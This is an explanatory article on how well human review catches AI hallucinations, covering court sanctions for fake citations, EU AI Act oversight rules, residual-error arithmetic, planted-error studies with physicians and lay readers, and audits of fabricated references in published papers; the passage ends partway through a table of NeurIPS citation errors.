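# Human verification of AI outputs: does checking everything remove hallucinations, and which errors remain?

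## What does a 100 percent review rate measure?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting likely next words. Some of that text is false, or has no support in the document it summarises or cites, and it usually reads as smoothly as the rest. Such content is commonly called hallucination. Organisations that use these models for reports, court filings or medical notes often respond by promising that a person will check every output before anyone relies on it. Promoters of AI were still insisting on "a human in the loop" in May 2026, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*.

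The review rate is the share of outputs recorded as reviewed by a person. If every report in the archive carries a reviewer's initials, the rate is 100 percent. How many errors remain in those reports depends on the detection rate, which is the share of the errors present that a review finds. You can't work out the detection rate from the initials. Errors that remain after review and correction are called residual errors, and they reach the client, the judge or the patient.

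### The errors a reviewer has to find

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines AI hallucinations as outputs that appear plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, distinguishes two kinds by what they contradict, which matters for a reviewer. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the material that the model received. In Cossio's example, an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says the regulator rejected it. An extrinsic hallucination conflicts with the outside world or with the model's training data. A reviewer who has the article can catch an intrinsic error by comparing the two texts, but catching an extrinsic one requires finding another source, and the reviewer may not know which source to look for. Both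 kinds fit a working definition of hallucination as content from an AI model that is false, or that its source does not support, but that the model presents as fact.

In March 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, over their briefs in a set of lawsuits about a city fireworks show. In the court's opinion in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) listed more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in an appendix, leaving out typos and anything else that might have been mere sloppiness. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not expressly find that generative AI had produced the citations, but the appendix still shows what such errors look like.

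Some entries are fabricated citations, which refer to sources that do not exist. The briefs cited a Sixth Circuit decision called "Berg v. Knox Cnty., TN". The judges could not find it in their own archive, and the brief in front of them was the only document on the legal database Westlaw that cited it. Other entries misreport real sources. *United Student Aid Funds v. Espinosa* is a Supreme Court case about a debtor who failed to serve a creditor with a summons, but the brief used it to complain about unreasonable deadlines and a lack of access to the court's electronic filing system. Three quotations attributed to *Fox v. Vice*, another real case, do not appear in it.

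The entry for "Jones v. Hamilton Cnty." contains several errors. The volume and page numbers lead to two unrelated cases from a different circuit. The Sixth Circuit did decide a case of that name, but in an unpublished decision a year later than the brief claimed. That decision supports one of the points for which the brief cited it but undermines another. The brief claimed that people who represent themselves are exempt from a fee-sanction statute, but the court in *Jones* upheld sanctions under that statute. Someone who searched only for the name would have found a real case and might well have stopped checking.

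Outside legal citation, three more kinds of error matter. A wrong figure may be miscopied from the source or miscalculated, as when a growth rate is worked out from the wrong base year. An unsupported inference draws a conclusion that correct facts don't support, such as claiming that a price cut caused sales to rise when the evidence shows only that prices fell and sales rose. An omission leaves out something the output should contain. Axios describes a Yale study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often left out important details, such as the duration of symptoms. An omission is hardly a hallucination in the strict sense, since it involves no false sentence, though Cossio counts dropping crucial details as an intrinsic hallucination when it leaves a misleading picture of the source. A reviewer who promises a correct document is still responsible for omissions.

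### How often leading models hallucinate in 2026

The AI company Vectara runs a widely used leaderboard that measures the share of a model's summaries containing information absent from the original article. The articles come from an unpublished collection, and Vectara designed the current one to be difficult even for the strongest models. The website Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) repeats Vectara's figures for March 2026, which were 10.4 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models added this information even though they had the article to work from. The figures don't cover models released since then.

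Leaderboard hallucination rates also do not carry over to other work. Intelligibberish points out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not already have a document for. Rates can fall as well as rise when the task changes. Shao cites a 2025 result in which ChatGPT hallucinated only 0.6 percent of the academic references it supplied on scientific topics with a broad and settled consensus, and describes the evidence as episodic. An organisation that wants to know how many errors its reviewers face has to measure the rate on its own task, because a leaderboard gives an order of magnitude at best.

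Better models may lower these rates, but Cossio summarises a proof that no model can reduce them to zero on everything. The proof treats the truth as a computable function *f* that gives each input one right answer, and the model as a computable function *h*. It shows that for any *h*, there is some *f* on which the model is wrong for infinitely many inputs, however much training it receives. The proof builds *f* by diagonalisation, going through the model's successive training states and picking, for each one, an answer that differs from that state's output. Cossio concludes that models cannot eliminate their own hallucinations and need external aids, including human control.

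That conclusion goes well beyond the theorem. The proof constructs a function to contradict a model, which is no basis for estimating how often the model will misquote an annual report. The proof also doesn't involve a reviewer, so it gives no reason to think that a person will catch the model's errors.

### Who requires a review, and of what

In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit adopted a California appeal court's rule that no brief should contain a citation, from generative AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". Irion and Egli each had to pay $15,000 and together owed their opponents' reasonable legal fees for three appeals and double costs. George Cardona, chief trial counsel of the State Bar of California, told Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* that lawyers must independently review and verify any AI-generated output, including analysis as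 well as citations, before relying on it or filing it. The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion also calls for human oversight and fact-checking.

The European Union's AI Act applies earlier, to the design of the system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the wording as amended in July 2026, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. For remote biometric identification, the article also requires, with some exceptions, separate verification by two competent people.

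Article 14 does not set a share of errors that overseers must find. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that even the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. They also argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little to address system design and context of use as causes of the bias.

Article 14 also does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postponed it. The date is now 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For AI in products that fall under EU product-safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. A market report that a consultant drafts with a chatbot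 does not obviously belong to either group, so people review much office work because of professional rules, contracts and fear of embarrassment.

Some people rely on review simply because they have faith in it. A speaker in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about AI once somebody looks it over.

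### What a sign-off can stand for

A reviewer can give the same "verified" sign-off after any of four checks, listed here from quickest to slowest. Reading for plausibility means judging whether the output sounds right without opening any source. An existence check means looking up whether a cited source exists and matches its stated details. A support check means reading the source to see whether it says what the output claims. Recomputation means working the figure out again from the data.

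A review rate can reach 100 percent even when nobody has checked anything. Straight Arrow News reports a Kansas case in which a federal judge fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 over error-filled briefs. One had used ChatGPT to help write them, and the other three had signed without checking. A log that counted signatures as reviews would have listed several reviews for those briefs.

Whether a check can find an error depends on the kind of error. For each kind, the middle column of the table gives the lightest check with a real chance of finding it, though a careless reviewer can still miss it.

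| Kind of error | Lightest check that can reliably expose it | Why a lighter check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Existence check | A made-up title looks like a real one |
| Real source, misreported | Support check | The source exists and its details match |
| Figure miscopied from a source | Support check | The wrong number is often as plausible as the right one |
| Figure miscalculated | Recomputation | Every input may be correct |
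| Unsupported inference | Support check, plus a test of the reasoning | Each fact is true taken singly |
| Omission | Reading the source for what the output lacks | There is no wrong sentence to notice |

The Sixth Circuit seems to have understood the difference. It ordered Irion and Egli to explain how they had cite-checked their briefs, not just to say that someone had, and to provide a copy of every cited authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis with the quoted passages highlighted. A lawyer who had done a support check could produce most of that in an afternoon. The two lawyers supplied none of it and instead attacked the validity of the order.

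Thorough checking also takes a lot of time, which gives reviewers a reason to stop at the quicker levels. Because of the fake citations, the court had to verify every citation individually before it could set the sanction, and Bush wrote that to call the appeals a burden "would be an understatement." Axios notes that double-checking AI output can use up the hours that the tool saved. Shao names budget, volume and ambiguity among the reasons people downstream struggle to filter out subtle hallucinations. A firm that reports both full review and most of the time savings of AI should therefore explain how it achieved both, although this evidence doesn't prove that any given firm's reviews are quick read-throughs.

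### The arithmetic of what is left

Suppose a batch of outputs contains *E* errors. People review a share *c* of the outputs, and a review finds a share *d* of the errors in front of it. If the errors fall evenly across reviewed and unreviewed outputs, the reviewed ones contain *cE* errors, of which the reviewers find *cdE*. If they also put right everything they find, the share of errors left is

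1 − *cd*.

A 100 percent review rate sets *c* to 1 and leaves 1 − *d*. The value of *d* could still be anything from 0 to 1. Take a firm that reviews 60 percent of its reports and finds 90 percent of the errors in them. It leaves 46 percent of its errors in place. A second firm reviews every report and finds half the errors, so it leaves 50 percent. The firm with the perfect review rate does slightly worse. (Where a firm picks out its riskiest reports for review, *c* should be the share of errors that sit in the reviewed reports, and the case for partial review improves.)

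The detection rate is also an average over errors that vary widely in how hard they are to find. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a firm produces 1,000 reports containing 500 errors in total and reviews every report. Of these errors, 400 are easy to find, such as a source that a quick search shows to be missing, and reviewers catch 95 percent of them. The other 100 are hard to find, such as an unsupported inference or a subtly misreported source, and reviewers catch 30 percent of them.

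| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present before review | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 30% | 82% |
| Caught | 380 | 30 | 410 |
| Left after review | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Share of all errors before review | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of all errors after review | 22% | 78% | 100% |

This review is worthwhile because it removes more than four errors in five. Full coverage matters: if the same reviewers checked only 80 percent of outputs, 172 errors would remain instead of 90. But hard errors, which were a fifth of the total before the review, are nearly four fifths of those that remain. The firm's log of corrections doesn't show this, because 380 of the 410 corrections, or 93 percent, concern easy errors. A manager who reads the log will conclude that the AI mostly makes the sort of mistake that reviewers catch.

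The split also affects where extra effort is most useful. Raising the detection rate for easy errors from 95 to 100 percent would remove 20 more errors, as would raising the rate for hard errors from 30 to 50 percent. The second change would still leave 50 hard errors that better checking could catch.

If the 90 surviving errors fall at random across 1,000 reports, the average is 0.09 errors per report, and 1 − *e*^(−0.09), or about 8.6 percent, of reports contain at least one. That is about 86 reports with errors, each initialed by a reviewer. The same calculation gives 39 percent before review. Real errors probably cluster. Bush quotes an observation from earlier court decisions that AI hallucinations are more likely where little or no authority exists for the point the user wants to make, and a report on such a point could easily contain several. With clustering, fewer reports contain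 errors, but those that do contain more of them on average.

The formula also assumes that reviewers repair every error they find and damage nothing else. Repairs can fail, particularly if the reviewer asks the model to fix the error. Axios describes the familiar exchange in which a chatbot admits a mistake and then makes another. A reviewer can also mistakenly change something that was right, for instance by replacing an unusual but accurate figure with a more familiar one. If the outputs contain *N* correct statements and reviewers introduce errors into a share *f* of those they check, the review adds *cfN* new errors.

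Because *N* is usually large, even a small *f* can add many errors. Suppose each of the 1,000 reports contains 50 correct statements and reviewers introduce errors into one in a thousand of them, which adds 50 errors. If one in ten repairs also fails, 41 of the 410 caught errors remain. The firm then has 181 residual errors, about twice the 90 in the table, although its review rate is still 100 percent.

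## How often do reviewers catch errors planted in AI output?

A firm can't calculate a detection rate from its log of corrections, because the log doesn't show how many errors reviewers missed. A second person could recheck the reviewed reports but will miss some errors too, so the firm will undercount the errors and overestimate the first reviewers' detection rate.

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, researchers plant known errors in the material. Because they know how many they planted, they can calculate the detection rate. If they plant four errors and a reviewer fixes one, the rate is 25 percent. They also know which statements are correct, so they can count how often reviewers reject one by mistake. However, the results depend heavily on which errors the researchers choose to plant.

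### Physicians editing drafted replies

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians handle messages that patients send through a clinic's website, or patient portal, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave each of 20 primary care physicians, from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington, 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians edited the replies and "sent" them, and the researchers checked whether the errors were still there.

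One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, by PcMED Project, reports that 20 physicians missed 66.6 percent of the erroneous drafts on average. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only five caught the error involving ketoacidosis. One physician fixed all four drafts, while the other 19 each sent at least one error to a fictitious patient.

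Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each erroneous draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft without correcting the error, which means that edits don't prove a physician read the draft carefully.

Medical Economics reports that 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent (15 people) believed the drafts were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a message containing an error.

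"Missed" here means that the error was still in the message when the physician sent it. A physician may have noticed the misspelled drug name and left it, thinking the patient would understand, though it's hard to imagine anyone knowingly leaving an error about a suspected blood clot. This is the right way to count residual errors because the patient receives the same message whether or not the physician noticed the error.

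Two of the four errors were effectively omissions, because the drafts left out a warning that the patient needed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI checkers for clinical notes, reports that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, a quarter to a third of each. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns legal drafting, argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work that the tool was meant to save. The physicians' similar catch rates for the two kinds of error fit poorly with that argument.

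The two can both be true. The physicians had the patient's own message, and any who diagnosed the child from the symptoms in it before reading the draft had done the work independently, which takes a trained doctor moments. A lawyer checking whether a brief has missed a controlling precedent has to search the case law. The equal rates could also be luck, since there were only two errors of each type.

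Human readers caught a larger share of omissions in other studies. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites Bedi and colleagues, who found that clinicians with access to the source document caught 50.4 percent of omissions, and treats this as an optimistic upper bound. It also cites Shen and colleagues, whose twelve radiologists caught 42 to 92 percent of omissions, with a mean of 61.8 percent. In Shen's study, the omissions were missing words that a reader could detect from the report itself, which is much easier than noticing that a fluent note never mentions a symptom.

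### Lay readers judging extracted answers

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied a task closer to office work: checking tables of facts that AI has extracted from documents, as companies and researchers now use it to do. The experiment used three popular-science articles about threatened animals. For each article, a language model filled in five fields: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

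The model answered all 15 questions correctly, so the researchers had to create errors. They told the same model to give "plausible but incorrect answers", then edited the results to match the correct answers in format and detail. For an article about capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct study location was Scotland and the false one was Alberta, Canada. The correct main finding was that feeding the birds' predators cut nest predation from 53 to 22 percent and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130 percent. The false finding was a 35 percent rise in breeding success and a 70 percent drop in predator sightings.

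The 162 participants were members of the US public, recruited online and split into three groups of 54. They knew that an AI had produced the answers and judged each one correct or incorrect. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article as a PDF. Another saw only the three paragraphs that a standard search formula ranked as most relevant to the answer. The last group saw only an explanation written by a language model. The final two rows of the table are not from the paper but from a calculation explained below.

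| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct (accuracy) | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted (derived) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

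Accuracy hardly differed between the groups, and the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = .08). A manager comparing the three methods on speed and accuracy would pick the AI explanation, even though reviewers who used it missed most of the errors.

To see this, let *d* again be the detection rate, and let *a* be the share of right answers that participants accepted. Right answers made up 0.7 of the total and wrong ones 0.3. A judgement is accurate if it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so

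accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*d*.

Participants accepted some right answers and also the wrong ones they failed to catch, so

acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *d*).

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *a* and leaves

accuracy − acceptance = 0.6*d* − 0.3,

which rearranges to

*d* = ½ + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6.

For the full article this is 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715)/0.6, or about 0.74. For the passages it is 0.5 + (0.831 − 0.647)/0.6, or about 0.81, and for the AI explanation 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865)/0.6, or about 0.40. Adding the two equations instead of subtracting them gives *a*.

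These figures are approximate because the 30 percent is an average and Irons and colleagues dropped some responses before the analysis. The true share of wrong answers may therefore have differed a little between groups. If it was between 27 and 33 percent, the detection rate is 72 to 76 percent for the full article, 78 to 84 percent for the passages, and 39 to 41 percent for the AI explanation.

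The paper shows accuracy on wrong answers in a bar chart and reports the statistical tests, but not the percentages, in the text. The tests agree with the derived values. The explanation group did significantly worse than the other two, by 1.18 standard deviations compared with the full-article group and 1.78 compared with the passages group. If a 33-point gap equals 1.18 standard deviations, the standard deviation of individual scores within a group is about 28 points. That is plausible because each person saw only four or five wrong answers, so catching one more or one fewer changes the score by at least 20 points.

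### How overall accuracy hid the missed errors

Because 70 percent of the answers were right, a participant who marked every answer correct without reading would have scored 70 percent while catching no errors. Compared with the full-article group, the explanation group scored about 7 points higher on right answers and about 33 points lower on wrong ones. Because there were more right answers than wrong ones, the gain adds about 5 points to overall accuracy and the loss subtracts only about 10, so overall accuracy fell by 5 points despite the much larger drop in error detection.

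With fewer errors the score becomes actively misleading. Suppose that only 5 percent of answers are wrong and that each group keeps the same values of *a* and *d*. The explanation group's accuracy would then be about 95 percent and the full-article group's about 90. Yet in 1,000 answers containing 50 errors, the explanation group would leave about 30 in place and the full-article group about 13. The ranking on accuracy flips once fewer than about 18 percent of answers are wrong. (Detection probably wouldn't hold steady, since people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is the prevalence effect.)

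Detection rates alone can also mislead, because they don't count the correct answers that reviewers reject. The passages group caught the most errors, 81 percent against 74 percent in the full-article group, but it also rejected about 16 percent of the correct answers, against 9 percent in the full-article group. Its higher detection rate may be due as much to a greater readiness to reject answers as to better judgment. Nearly a third of its rejections were mistaken, and "correcting" those answers would add new errors.

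The explanations were also biased towards endorsing the answer. The researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In some cases the model instead explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants in this group could not open the article to check whether it supported the answer, so many of the errors they caught may have been ones that the explanation pointed out. The 40 percent is best read as the detection rate of people who rely on a second AI that tends to endorse the answer. An AI instructed to look for faults might well do better, and Irons and colleagues call for tests of explanations that set out the evidence without recommending a verdict.

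Participants who caught two errors in five felt about as sure as those who caught three in four. Average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 on a five-point scale in all three groups, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a document is free of errors. The explanation group trusted the AI that had written the answers more than the others did, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group and 4.3 in the passages group.

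### Why summaries were harder than single facts

Two of the five fields, the location and the technology, had short answers, and the other three called for a list or a summary. All three groups judged the short answers about equally well. Participants did worse on the longer answers, where the full-article group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group. The full-article group also scored higher than the passages group, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

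A reader can check a location by finding one sentence. A summary contains several claims, and the evidence for them may be scattered across the article, so three paragraphs can easily omit some of it. False summaries can also be partly true. The false answer on recommended actions kept the feeding programme and the Scottish estates from the real recommendation, but added hunting restrictions and a public education campaign. A reader who recognises the true part has some reason to be less careful with the rest. They would also need to establish that the article never recommends the added actions before they could confidently reject them.

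The groups reacted in opposite ways when answers became hard to judge. The explanation group accepted more of the longer answers, possibly to avoid effort, Irons and colleagues suggest. The passages group accepted fewer of them than the full-article group, perhaps because its members preferred to reject what they couldn't confirm. The researchers added this comparison after the main analysis and label it exploratory. If this result holds up, it is a concern for office documents, where people usually read the summary.

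### Missing an error that is in plain view

In both experiments, reviewers had to find or recall the evidence against an error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed that difficulty in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in one version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in another, where only one was. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to either a colleague or an AI grading system, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

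A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points from the fair grade. When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up about 1.6 points from the fair grade on average, and those who thought it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points away. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22 percent. When the proposed grade was too generous, the gap was 1.8 points under the AI label and 1.9 under the human one, which is not a reliable difference.

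These averages don't show how many teachers fully corrected the grade, so they aren't detection rates. They do show that about half of an obvious error can remain after review by a professional who has everything needed to correct it. Most of the shortfall also occurred when teachers believed the grade came from a colleague. People may miss many errors in a colleague's work too, but neither Biro and colleagues nor Irons and colleagues asked anyone to review the same errors attributed to a human. Their results therefore can't show how many errors reviewers missed because the output came from an AI.

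The AI label affected harsh grades most among teachers who were under 51, held postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between some of these groups are uncertain. The employees who are most enthusiastic about AI may therefore not be the best at checking its output.

### How the choice of errors sets the score

Radiologists have caught a much larger share of planted errors than Biro's physicians did. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review article, describes a study by Gertz and colleagues that used 200 radiology reports seeded with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3 percent of the errors, while attending physicians and residents caught 80.0 percent. GPT-4, tested for comparison, caught 82.7 percent.

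The task explains at least part of the difference. These readers were proofreading, so they knew to look for errors, and a spelling mistake is visible on the page. The physicians in the portal study had a message to send, and they could spot one of the errors only if they thought of ketoacidosis.

Several planted-error tests from 2026 in law, software and academic publishing used AI systems as reviewers, so their scores do not measure how well lawyers, programmers or journal referees would do. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a researcher from the teacher study complained that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it. The AI tests do still show how much detection rates depend on which errors are planted.

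*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short programs per experiment. Some bugs were wrong only by the conventions of a trade, such as an insurance calculation that always divided by 365 when the convention was to use the actual number of days in the year. AI reviewers' catch rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending largely on how much of the convention they could infer from the code. A different mix of bugs could therefore produce almost any average catch rate.

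Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven errors they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. This result fits the legal argument about omissions better than Biro's does. Litvak did not count how many sound passages the systems wrongly flagged.

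Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, found 84.4 percent of the errors when it could search for sources over several steps. But its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, was only 55.0 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. If both figures are averages over the same excerpts, precision was about 41 percent, so roughly six in ten of the alarms a lawyer had to investigate would be false.

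### How far the results carry over to real reviews

The portal study is small. Five of its 20 physicians (25 percent) caught the ketoacidosis, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 49 percent. More physicians would narrow the interval, but the study would still rest on four errors. The safest reading is that experienced doctors can miss most of a set of serious errors. A hospital could not use the 33 percent as a constant in a risk model.

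Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer review, people rated 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers and judged 34 percent to be incoherent with the surrounding sentences. An alert reader might notice the mismatch without understanding the error. Irons and colleagues reduced this problem by editing the false answers, although moving a Scottish study to Canada is still a fairly big mistake.

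Errors were also unnaturally frequent, affecting 22 percent of the portal drafts and 30 percent of the extracted answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the same concern about a mammogram study in which a simulated AI gave wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, and warns against applying the study's figures directly to practice. Reviewers have less reason to stay alert when errors are rarer, so these experiments may overstate how often they catch them. Biro and colleagues suspected that reviewers had begun to grow less alert even over their 18 messages, because most of the drafts were fine.

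Low stakes could have the opposite effect. No real patient was waiting for a reply, and the lay participants were earning $12 an hour for a task that took about 17 minutes. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), which found that web search results helped people detect hallucinations, notes that its participants had no motivation of their own to find an accurate answer. A professional whose name goes on the document has more reason to care. A simulation also leaves out the professional's workload, which may mean 60 more messages to get through before going home.

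Irons and colleagues also excluded an article from a participant's results if the participant never opened the PDF, opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers, or finished in under 30 seconds. They replaced anyone with two or more excluded articles. These exclusions make sense in a comparison of tools, but they mean that the 74 percent figure covers only people who had at least opened the source. The average across everyone who signs off a document could be far lower, since three of the four lawyers in the Kansas case signed without checking at all.

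Reviewers' instructions probably matter too. The lay participants had to mark every answer correct or incorrect, so they had to consider whether each one was true. The physicians were told to review and edit, which they could do without considering whether a given sentence was true. The lay readers with the full article caught about 74 percent of errors, and the physicians caught about 33 percent. The instructions can't explain the whole gap, because the errors, the evidence and the people also differed. However, most office review resembles the physicians' task, in that someone opens a finished draft, tidies the wording and sends it on.

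## Does checking remove fabricated citations?

Fabricated citations should be the easiest errors for a reviewer to remove. Spotting ketoacidosis in a patient's message takes medical training, but anyone can search for a title, and databases cover most of what people cite in science and law. Checking that every reference exists should therefore leave very few invented ones.

Looking up references settled most, but not all, of the suspicious cases in a check by journalists at *Nature* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*). The team used software to rank more than 4,000 publications from 2025, then examined the 100 most suspicious by hand. For a doubtful reference, they followed the link, searched the web and went through the journal's archives. They found that 65 of the publications cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, and they cleared another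 22. The remaining 13 were unresolved, in some cases because the references named articles in regional journals in languages other than English.

Editors who look references up also find plenty of fakes. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses software to flag odd references and checks those herself, which she did not do before 2025.

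Neither result measures how often checkers catch fabricated citations, so the claim that checking every cited source exists removes nearly all of them rests mostly on reasoning about how lookup works. The reasoning is good, but it makes it harder to explain why so many fabricated citations are published.

### What audits of published papers found

In a letter published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported an audit of references in biomedical papers. They started from 2.47 million papers, dated January 2023 to February 2026, in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains the method. Software looked up each reference's identifier in a database and compared the record with the details in the citing paper.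 Mismatched references went through further filters and a search of four databases. The team classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four contained the cited work.

Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 were classed as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and among papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Publishers had taken no action on over 98 percent of the affected papers by the time of the audit, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

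The team estimated the system's precision at 91 percent, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged were false alarms. Practical Neurology points out that the team did not estimate recall, or the detection rate, so the audit may have missed a great deal. HealthDay (2026) reports that the team left out 23 percent of the references because they had no PubMed identifier. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so it could enter the audit only if it carried another article's identifier. A commenter on Retraction Watch argued that the most blatant fakes are probably among the excluded references.

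Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided that problem by searching for titles. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three sites where researchers post papers before journals review them. They first searched two large databases for each title. Then they removed entries that were not academic references, cleaned up badly extracted titles and searched again, and used Google Scholar to look for the titles they still hadn't found.

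Some references fail such a search for innocent reasons, such as a garbled file or an obscure publisher. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the unmatched rate before chatbots came into wide use, when it was fairly stable, and counted only the later excess over that baseline as hallucinations. This method can't show which references are fake, but it avoids counting ordinary human errors as AI fabrications, provided that the innocent failures stayed at their old rate.

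By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Assuming the trend held to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations in the four collections in 2025.

Both audits show the problem growing, but their estimates of its size differ widely. At Zhao's rate of 0.27 percent, PubMed Central papers, which average about 51 references, would contain one fabricated reference for every seven papers. Topaz's affected papers averaged 1.4 fabricated references each, so his rate for early 2026 works out to one for about every 190 papers. The excluded references probably explain much of the gap. Zhao's method may also count too many, because a real article whose title an AI has reworded can look like one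 that doesn't exist. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two.

Both teams found that the fabricated citations were spread across many papers, with few in each. In Topaz's audit, 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two. An editor therefore can't find most of the fabricated citations by looking for obviously bad papers. Some papers do contain many, such as an article on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were made up, each attributed to real urologists.

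### What peer review catches

Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and later appeared in journals. Of the hallucinated citations in the preprints, 85.3 percent remained in the published versions. Review and editing therefore removed at most about 15 percent of the hallucinated citations in these accepted papers, since authors may have dropped some for unrelated reasons.

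Journals do better at rejecting bad manuscripts. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a reference checker to publishers, told *Nature* that the tool flags about ten times as many doubtful citations in submissions as in published work. This is compatible with Zhao's finding, because a manuscript rejected for its references would not be in Zhao's comparison unless another journal took it. arXiv's moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, but they also reject a disproportionate number of papers with fake citations. Even so, an estimated 78.8 percent of the non-existent citations get past them.

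Fabricated citations also got past reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference whose authors and reviewers study the systems that produce such citations. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025, each reviewed by three to five experts, and reported 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the 100 citations by their most obvious fault.

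| Type | Number | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | A plausible title, but nothing under it in any database |
| Partial corruption | 27 | Some real details, such as familiar authors, with others wrong |
| Hijacked identifier | 4 | A working link that opens an unrelated paper |
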